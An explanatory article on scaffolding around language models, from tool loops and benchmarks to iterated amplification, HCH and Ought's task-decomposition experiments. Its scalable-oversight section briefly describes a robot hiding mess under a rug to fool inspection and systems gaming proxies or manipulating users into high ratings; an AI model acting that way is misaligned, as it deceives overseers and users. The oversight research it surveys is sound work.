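# Scaffolding for language models, from iterated amplification to agent harnesses

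## What a language model does alone and what scaffolding adds

Scaffolding is the software and procedures around a language model that let it do more than it could in a single run, without changing the model itself. It includes the instructions that precede a question, the programs the model can call, the notes carried from one run to the next and the loop that runs the model repeatedly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines scaffolding as additional software that helps AI models and systems perform certain tasks, giving the example of an external calculator that improves a system's mathematics. Many engineers say *harness* instead, which *Harness Engineering* (2026) treats as a near-synonym.

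Most people use language models with much of this software already in place. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the *model* from the *system*. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. Users cannot easily tell which abilities come from the model and which from the software around it.

### A single call

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights using a very large body of text. Given a text called the prompt, the trained model produces new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A run from prompt to finished output is a *call*. A call does not change the weights, so the model is the same afterwards.

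Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This takes more computing power and lets them solve harder problems, but even a long chain of thought happens within a single call and is subject to that call's limits.

One of those limits is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the response. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model learned from in training. The company's larger models of mid-2026 have room for a million tokens, enough for several long novels. But accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

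A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the whole conversation with every new message. In the example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a two-word greeting takes 12 tokens of input. The next request, which contains the greeting, the model's reply and a new question, takes 30. A developer can even write the model's earlier "replies" by hand, since the model has no record to compare them with. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores the conversation outside the model, on Anthropic's servers, but a stored thread expires five minutes after the last request.

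Finally, a model alone cannot act. It can write an email or a command that deletes a file, but another program has to send the email or run the command. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." For the same reason, a model alone cannot look up today's weather or the contents of a company's database, because it has only its weights and its prompt to draw on.

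### The parts of a scaffold

| Part | What it does | Limit it lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the task, the rules and the form of the answer | The weights hold nothing about this particular job |
| Examples | Put a few solved cases in the prompt | The weights do not learn from calls, so the cases have to come with the question |
| Parser | Finds the answer or request in the model's output | The output is plain text, which other programs cannot use as it stands |
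| Tools | Carry out a search, a calculation or a file edit that the model asks for | The model cannot act, fetch new facts or guarantee exact results |
| Stored memory | Saves text outside the model and puts it into later prompts | Calls share no memory, and the context window is limited |
| Loop | Calls the model again with the result of the last step | A single call ends before any result comes back |
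| Checks | Test an output, with code or another call, before anything depends on it | A call has no outside test of its own output |
| Further copies | Run several calls on the same task or on parts of it | One call has one context window and makes one attempt |
| Stopping rule | Ends the loop on an answer, an error or a spent budget | None of the model's own: it keeps the loop from running forever |

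Researchers divide this list in different ways. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), each of which can be on or off, giving 32 combinations. Its planning component is an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, and its reflection component is a request that the model evaluate its work after each step, so much of a scaffold is just more text in the prompt. *SIA* (2026) lists parts that are closer to the code: a fixed opening prompt, the program that routes tool requests, and the program that extracts an answer from the model's response.

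The parts can also interfere with one another. Stored memory returns to the model as text, so it competes with the task for space in the context window (*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). The scaffold must also choose which notes to retrieve. A common method picks those most similar to the current question, so a question about investment advice may not retrieve the safety rules that should govern the answer. When the window fills up, the scaffold can also replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. This frees space but may lose a detail that matters later.

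Memory and a loop can together produce results that no single step contains. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a minimal example, in which the model can answer only whether one point in a network links directly to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and a list of those it has still to explore. By querying the model about one link at a time, it determines whether any route joins two distant points, without the model ever having to consider a route.

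### A worked example

Suppose someone asks for 48,317 × 2,906, and the scaffold has a calculator. A dozen lines of pseudocode are enough:

```
rules = "To multiply, write CALC(a * b) and stop. To finish, write ANSWER and the number."
text = rules + newline + "What is 48,317 × 2,906?"
repeat at most 5 times:
    output = model(text)                  # one call
    text = text + newline + output
    if output starts with "ANSWER":
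        return the number that follows
    if output has the form CALC(a * b), with a and b whole numbers:
        text = text + newline + "RESULT " + multiply(a, b)
    else:
        text = text + newline + "ERROR Write CALC or ANSWER."
return "no answer after 5 calls"
```

On the first call the model receives exactly this text:

```
To multiply, write CALC(a * b) and stop. To finish, write ANSWER and the number.
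What is 48,317 × 2,906?
```

Its output is `CALC(48,317 * 2,906)`, and the call is over. The model has multiplied nothing. The scaffold recognises the form of the request, does the multiplication in ordinary code, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. On the second call the model receives this:

```
To multiply, write CALC(a * b) and stop. To finish, write ANSWER and the number.
What is 48,317 × 2,906?
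CALC(48,317 * 2,906)
RESULT 140,409,202
```

This time the model outputs `ANSWER 140,409,202`, and the scaffold returns the number. The model retains nothing from the first call, so the earlier request is in its input only because the scaffold copied it there.

These lines contain most of the parts in the table. The first line holds the instructions, the variable `text` is the memory for the duration of the task, and the two tests on the output act as a parser. Requiring *a* and *b* to be whole numbers is a small check. Koos (2026) recommends such checks in *How to Build an AI Agent Harness from Scratch in TypeScript* because anything a model generates is untrusted input. If the output were `CALC(delete all files)`, this scaffold would add an error message and try again. The limit of five calls is the stopping rule.

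Commercial versions differ mainly in format. Anthropic's models request a tool through a structured block that names the tool and its arguments, accompanied by a signal that the model has stopped to use a tool. The developer's program keeps looping as long as it receives that signal. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs both the tool and the loop on its own machines, so the model's vendor may run part of the scaffold where the developer can't see it.

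A strong model of late 2026 does not need the calculator for this calculation. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 120 multiplications of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, without tools, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every one right. Small models do much worse. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, at most a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and the models answered between 25% and 61% correctly. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, because it tended to get the size of the number right and some of the digits wrong. A 1.1% error in the example would be about one and a half million.

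Even strong models need a calculator to be certain of getting arithmetic right. Mohsenvand found that when adding two 1,000-digit numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol got 1 in 20 sums wrong and Claude Opus 5.5 got 3 in 20 wrong, and the wrong answers looked just like the right ones.

A tool does not remove every error, however. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested an older generation of models on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. On long numbers, every model fell well short of 100% accuracy except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and it failed when it skipped the program or miscopied the result. The model in the pseudocode above could fail in the same ways, by writing `ANSWER` and a guess on the first call or by dropping a digit on the second. A scaffold could prevent the miscopying by returning the calculator's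 result directly, but it could then handle only questions whose answer is a single product.

### Where the scaffold ends

The scaffold is everything outside the model's weights that structures its calls and acts on its outputs. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* recommends using *agent* to mean the model plus everything around it that lets it act. Fine-tuning, or further training on additional data, is not part of the scaffold because it changes the weights. Altering a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text, is not part of the scaffold either.

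Mohsenvand's system contains all of these. It does long arithmetic with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run in a web browser on a laptop. The scaffold is an ordinary program that lays out the digits on a grid, shows the model three cells at a time, and writes down the digit and carry the model returns. At first the model gave the right output for only 12 of the 2,446 possible three-cell views. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt, which is still scaffolding, raised the score to 158 of 2,380 at best. Mohsenvand then fine-tuned the model by training a small set of extra weights, about 1.2% of the model's size, and it got all 2,446 right. In a separate experiment, Mohsenvand shifted the activations after the twentieth of the model's 24 layers towards a different answer. The output changed to that answer in 159 of 160 steps, though the prompt and weights were unchanged.

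The definition is clear, but a model's skill at using a scaffold can come from training. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular formats for editing files and running commands, and reports that the model uses these more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. That skill is in the model's weights, even though the tools are part of the scaffold. Similarly, an instruction to reason step by step before answering is scaffolding, but a trained habit of doing so is not.

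The phrase *base model* has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for the product of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, before developers refine the model to follow instructions or reason at length. In writing about scaffolds, it often means whatever model the scaffold calls, however much developers have refined it. Gai and colleagues use it this way, and so does *SIA*, whose "base model" is gpt-oss-120b, a finished reasoning model. *Underlying model* is a less ambiguous name for the second meaning.

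### Benchmarks and pass rates

Claims about how much a scaffold adds usually rest on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks that a system solves, on the first attempt unless stated otherwise. Mohsenvand's full comparison had 220 problems, including both sums and products. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of them, a pass rate of 98.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. Each model attempted each problem only once, and a second run might have given slightly different results, so the one-problem gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't show which is better.

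A pass rate describes a model together with its scaffold and settings. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems when it answered directly but only 3 when it reasoned first, because in all 217 failures the reasoning used up the 32,768-token limit. Pass rates also depend on the scoring rule. Mohsenvand counted only the last number a model marked as its final answer. Bie and colleagues accepted a response if any number in it was correct, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passed when the answer was 1234.

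Larger scaffolds differ in more ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that Aider gives the model no tools, while SWE-agent gives it 35. If two such agents also run on different models, a reader can't tell from their pass rates whether the model or the scaffold made the difference. To find out, an experimenter has to hold one constant and change the other.

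## Iterated amplification, 2016 to 2018

Measuring a pass rate requires a person or a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, and some tasks have neither. For example, nobody can look at two designs for a city's transit system and say with confidence which will serve the city better in the long run. Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI on such tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described it in blog posts from 2016 onwards and tested a simple version with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. It centres on a scaffold in which a person splits a question into parts, passes the parts to copies of a model, and combines the answers.

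### The problem of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that take less time to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can do well on both by hiding the mess under the rug.

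The paper calls this problem *scalable oversight*. One remedy it proposes is to show the robot its true score only occasionally and let it learn which easily obtained signals predict that score. In another, a top-level agent delegates parts of the job to sub-agents and rewards them for finishing, so only the top-level agent depends on the rare true score.

The term "scalable oversight" now covers a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The office worker in the 2016 example could have judged the cleaning with enough time, but a person supervising such a system might not be able to judge its work at all.

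*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their *training signal*, the information a model gets during training about how well it is doing. A program can supply the signal for Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for labelling images or driving. Iterated amplification is meant for a third, harder group of tasks, which the paper calls "beyond human scale" because no single person can do them or take in enough information to judge them. Examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

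Developers could wait to see how such tasks turn out, but each new data point about a transit system would take ten years. They could also train on a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimized the proxy hard enough might learn to make results look better than they are or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Christiano's approach to this problem relies on two assumptions about people, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states with an example. First, a person who can't do a whole task can still divide it into clear smaller parts. For instance, they can divide "defend a collection of servers and routers" into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Second, a person can do very small pieces of the task, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks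 suspicious.

### Amplification

Christiano's 2016 post *Capability amplification* defines amplification as turning a weak policy into a better one, typically by using it many times. A policy is any rule that maps inputs to outputs. In his example, the policy A is a question-answering program that answers "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with access to A instead asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person and A together form the amplified policy, written A⁺.

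The post then describes more elaborate arrangements. In the first, a "leader" running on A can start other agents that also run on A, give each an ID number and ask them questions. In the next, those agents can start agents of their own. In the last, all the agents share an external memory and can run programs on its contents. These are several parts of a modern scaffold, though Christiano described them as a way to define good behaviour for an AI system. He thought the most useful early experiments would use people in place of A, each working for perhaps an hour.

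### HCH

An amplified policy can be amplified again, and Christiano considers what happens if this continues forever. If the starting policy does nothing, amplifying it once gives a person working alone, and amplifying it again gives a person who can consult people working alone. Each further round adds a layer of consultants. The rule is easy to write down, but the work grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

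Christiano had already named something very like the end point of this process in a January 2016 post, which he republished in November 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH*. In the post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered it as the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning what a person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone has. In the version on the website Arbital, also titled *Humans consulting HCH*, he calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

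HCH is an ideal that nobody can run as a program, because it requires perfect imitation of a person and puts no limit on the number of copies. Christiano notes in *Capability amplification* that the result of repeating amplification forever is uncomputable, so no computer could produce it even with unlimited time.

The definition also leaves open what Hugh does with the machine. One reader of the 2018 post asked how the recursion ends, since a Hugh who passes on every question creates an infinite chain in which nobody does any work. Another replied that it ends if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler questions. A third pointed out that many patterns of answers could satisfy the definition. For instance, a "universal answer" might brainwash any Hugh who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition unless the chains of questions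 end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

The same reader asked what Christiano would expect from a finite version, with ten levels of people who each think for one day and put ten questions to the level below. That is about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. His guess assumed that people could also pass around pointers, which are references to particular agents. The research organisation Ought explains in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* that a pointer lets someone ask a consultant a follow-up question, or give a colleague access to that consultant, without repeating everything the consultant has seen.

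Christiano also defined versions that someone could build. In one, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting P's predictions. This system can't be more capable than P, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. The 2018 experiments are based on training P on answers produced with P's help.

### How iterated amplification trains a model

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the person H and the model X. Amplifyᴴ(X) is the composite system in which H answers a question with the help of several copies of X. Ordinarily X would learn from H's own answers. In iterated amplification it learns from the answers of the composite. Four processes run at the same time:

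1. A program draws a question Q, and H answers it with X's help. H asks a subquestion Q₁ and X returns a subanswer A₁. This happens a fixed number of times, k, and then H gives a final answer A. The program saves the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. A second model, H′, trains on these transcripts until it can predict what H would do at each point, both which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give.
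3. The program draws many more questions, and H′ answers them with X's help. This time the program saves only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs, learning to go from Q to A directly.

The fourth process is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to produce in one run what a larger system produces in several. The predictor H′ is used to save the person's time. It has to learn only how H divides questions and combines answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. But H′ has to keep learning, because H's decisions depend on X's subanswers, which keep changing.

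At first X answers at random and can't help H. H can answer the easiest questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns those answers too. The composite is always a little more capable than X alone, and as X catches up, the composite also improves because X is part of it. Christiano and colleagues describe the composite as a "moving target" for X. To keep training stable, they built the composite from a running average of recent versions of X.

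The finished X answers questions without H, subquestions or transcripts. If all goes well, it approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, but it may reach its answers by a different method from H's. The scaffold exists only to produce training data, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still classes iterated amplification with methods that use oversight to produce training signals. Later experiments examined whether one call can do the work of a whole scaffold.

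### The thirteenth power of a permutation

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper shows how the pieces fit together. A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of items. Write σ(x) for the item to which the rule sends x, and σ¹³(x) for the result of applying the rule 13 times. H may look up σ(x) for one item at a time, and divides higher powers as follows:

```
σ²ᵏ(x)   = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))
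```

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). Similarly, σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x)), and σ³(x) = σ(σ(σ(x))). Suppose σ rearranges eight items, sending 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 3 and 3 back to 1.

| Question | What H asks | Source of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ³(1) | σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 6, σ(6) = 8 | Three lookups | 8 |
| σ⁶(1) | σ³(1) = 8, σ³(8) = 7 | X, twice | 7 |
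| σ¹³(1) | σ⁶(1) = 7, σ⁶(7) = 5, σ(5) = 2 | X, twice, then one lookup | 2 |

H can compute cubes without help, so X can learn those first. Sixth powers require only cubes, and thirteenth powers require only sixth powers and a lookup. No question requires X to compute a power more than half as large as the one asked for. In the experiments, powers of 4 to 7 depended on powers of 2 and 3, powers of 8 to 15 depended on powers of 4 to 7, and so on up to 63.

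The program draws questions from every level throughout training, so nobody has to decide when X moves up a level. While X is still bad at sixth powers, the training answers for thirteenth powers are mostly wrong, and they improve as X does. This works only if the program also draws the subquestions often enough for X to learn them, and Christiano and colleagues chose their mix of questions to ensure this.

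Iterated amplification takes less work than plain recursion. With a trained X, H needs three questions to find either σ¹³(x) or σ⁶³(x), which would take 13 and 63 lookups without X.

Errors can accumulate. If X got 95% of sixth powers right and its errors were independent, the composite would get only 90% of thirteenth powers right, and X would then learn from those answers. Christiano and colleagues found that the composite was only slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and both continued to improve.

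### The experiments

The paper has five tasks, each a small puzzle about a set of facts. X was a transformer, the same type of neural network as today's language models, but it read short strings drawn from a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols. The last column gives the total number of times the experimenters had to consult H throughout training.

| Task | Question | How H divides it | Queries to H |
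|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of a rule? | Apply half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, if x depends on y and z, which depend on other variables? | Find y and z, then look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of linked points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
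| Shortest path | How many links separate x from y in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained networks on the correct answers by supervised learning. The networks trained by iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the supervised ones. The researchers had not hoped to do better, since amplification relied only on a way of dividing questions, without the correct answers.

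Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H. X also trained on a vast number of questions and answers, but H′ and X produced these themselves, so the saving was in the work that an outside expert would have to do. Christiano and colleagues expect this saving to carry over to realistic tasks, because dividing a question is easier than answering it alone, though they also expect such tasks to require many more queries.

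Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. To produce one training answer, the program ran both X and H′ between 3 and 10 times. It then used each answer about ten times in training, so producing answers took about as much computation as learning from them. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, which kept the total running time the same.

The most important simplification was replacing the person in the role of H with a hand-written algorithm that divided every question correctly. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments therefore "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it. OpenAI planned to use people later.

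The experimenters also chose puzzles whose answers a program can check, so that they could measure accuracy. The intended tasks lack such a check. X learned by copying answers, whereas many real applications would probably need to train X to maximise a reward based on the composite's judgments. The experimenters could write down a suitable mix of questions for these puzzles in advance, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to work out which subquestions might come up and include them.

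The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that a model can learn from a target that depends on the model itself, without the process breaking down, when the method of dividing questions is sound. The wider hope remains far from everyday practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

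### Expert Iteration and AlphaZero

Game-playing programs had already used much the same cycle. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named it Expert Iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The "expert" is a slow search program that plays out thousands of possible continuations before each move. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to pick the expert's moves without searching. The network then guides the search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate.

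Distillation and amplification both worked well in Hex. The network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to copy, so almost no playing strength was lost in distillation. The search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the unguided search. Doubling the number of continuations without adding a network gave a win rate of only 56%.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, learned chess this way from random play and surpassed the leading program Stockfish after four hours of training. Its network looks at a position and outputs **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a prediction of the result. Training minimises this quantity:

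```
(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²
```

Here π stands for the search's own probabilities for each move. The middle term distils the search into the network by pushing **p** towards π, just as X learns from Amplifyᴴ(X). The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The first term compares the predicted result with *z*, the game's actual result under the rules of chess (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win). Iterated amplification has no such term, because nobody can compute *z* for the tasks it is meant for. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H divides questions and combines the answers.

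Christiano drew the parallel himself in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post about AlphaZero's predecessor. In the comments he conceded that the game program is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. Even if both players move at random, one of them wins, and the program learns something true from the result. A model that consults copies of itself gets no such correction. The experiments partly made up for this with the lookups, which always returned the right answer.

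Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pressed the point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in March 2018. He imagined a Go-playing network that chooses better moves the longer it runs, up to a limit. A developer could train a second network to produce the result of a long run immediately, then start again from that network and repeat. The moves would stop improving past the limit, and without an outside score the developer could not detect this from the process itself. Christiano replied that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, but the 2018 experiments did not test that belief.

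### Whether many copies can do better than one

Amplification works only if H and several copies of X can outperform a single copy. Christiano and colleagues defend this assumption with the transit system example. One copy of X could estimate construction costs, another could look for groups of passengers the design serves badly, and a third could forecast demand. Each could divide its own question further, for instance by finding comparable projects and asking how this one differs. A person would then weigh the results, which involves value judgments as well as facts. They hope X would learn those judgments along with the skill.

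Many tasks seem hard to divide up this way. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano gave the example of writing a very good textbook on general relativity using only people who have never met calculus and who work for one day each. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem". None of them could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over a great many people, who would still have to write correct sentences.

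Yudkowsky raised a similar objection. His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that no everyday metaphor explains. He did not see how agents who can only just learn algebra in a day could invent it, unless they were carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. In that case the system might do harm even if every agent meant well, because an agent can't object to a harmful plan if it sees only a fragment that means nothing to it. Christiano accepted that this could happen, and that amplification is useful only if it adds capability without also adding a search for harmful goals.

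In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues address a different worry, that dividing a task is wasteful. They say the collaboration "just needs to help *at all*", though they accept that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. If ten copies of X together do 10% better than one, X can learn from their work, and the next round starts from a better X. Christiano and colleagues add that coordinating copies is easier than managing people. The copies can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel, and they have no office politics or conflicting interests.

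This answers the charge of inefficiency well, but it doesn't help with the textbook. If no set of subanswers brings H closer to understanding relativity, the gain from that round is zero, and repeating it achieves nothing. A 10% improvement is also worth little if X loses most of it in distillation. Anthony and colleagues point out that progress in Expert Iteration likewise depends both on how far the expert surpasses the apprentice and on how much of that lead the apprentice learns.

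Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and that argument alone would not settle the disagreement. He proposed that they find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and run the experiment.

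## Tests of splitting hard tasks into small ones, 2018 to 2025

Ought was already planning such experiments. In its *factored cognition* project, it investigated whether people can answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who doesn't know the overall task (Ought, 2018). HCH and iterated amplification both depend on this being possible. Ought built two open-source prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, but Stuhlmüller, its chief executive, acknowledged that the early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research background.

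By late 2019 Ought had more than 60 participants. It had also moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the job of checking an expert's work, which it called *factored evaluation*.

### Judging claims about film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a text that none of them had read. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

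Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in all.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 55% |
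| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the judges learned something from the pieces. But Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data, separately for each row, mainly to avoid accepting false claims. Under another reasonable rule, which required a median estimate of at least 75%, accuracy in the last row fell to 55%. Ought also could not tell whether adding subclaims improved on quotes alone.

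The acceptance rate for true claims was low partly because every step of an argument had to pass, and arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If each step of a sound argument passes 81% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of sound arguments pass, close to the 42% in the experiment.

Some claims were hard to judge from short quotes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which he meant immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, such as one character having graduated from college, but the second expert could not fit them into a short quote. In another review, a long paragraph conveyed that the film was good, although no single sentence did. Judges also tended not to notice when evidence was missing, and a quote could not show them that it was.

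### Summarising whole books

The first large test with a language model came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The model's context window held only 2,048 tokens, so a program divided each book by a fixed rule:

1. It cut the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each in at most 128 tokens.
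2. It joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, giving about 20 longer summaries.
3. It repeated this with groups of up to eight until one summary remained, usually after one or two more levels.

Each call also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so the model had some idea of the story so far.

Training began with the opening passages of books and moved up the tree. Paid labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better of two summaries by the model, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to produce summaries that the second model scored highly. The method is a version of iterated amplification in which a program does all the dividing. Wu and colleagues did not attempt the last stage of distillation, which would train a single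 model to summarise a whole book directly.

Splitting the task made supervision much faster. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree took.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

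Summary quality fell toward the top of the tree, and summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step because errors from every level ended up in the final text. In a separate test, another model answered questions about stories using only the summaries. It scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when given the second-highest level of summaries, and 18.5 when given only the top one. An existing system that looked up passages in the original text scored 32.0.

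Labellers compared each summary with the text the model had been given, and above the first level that text was itself a set of summaries. A summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from an earlier one could therefore earn a high mark. Labellers also agreed with one another less often when the summaries they were working from were less coherent. Training on the whole tree gave no better results than training on its first branch, and Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why.

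Other errors came from splitting up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small details throughout a book imply a growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the summary of the whole book misses the theme.

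### Answering questions about scientific papers

Ought returned to the problem with a research assistant called Elicit. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) began with a two-step program. A small model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered the question from that paragraph. The developers ran the program on papers with known answers, found the step that had failed, improved or subdivided it, and ran the program again. The table gives accuracy on papers held back for testing.

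| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups of participants in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well each group kept to its treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% | 69% |

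Visible intermediate steps made the errors easy to locate. On the question of how well patients kept to their treatment, 80% of the first program's errors were failures to find information that was in the paper. In all 51 of these cases the fault lay in the choice of paragraph. (Whether a model's written steps show its actual reasoning is a separate problem.)

The gains on the placebo question came almost entirely from a procedure that asked about every paragraph and combined the answers, rather than from copying how an expert thinks. The developers also wrote a procedure that followed their own reasoning, which listed the groups in the trial, described each, and decided whether any received a placebo. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, nearly as well as the paragraph-by-paragraph procedure, but it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

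Adding more steps did not always help. A better method of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy on the treatment question from 53% to 61%. Adding a step that discarded redundant paragraphs lowered it to 54%, and adding a step that filled in missing context had the same effect. The rise to 70% came from putting solved examples in the prompt, which is not decomposition.

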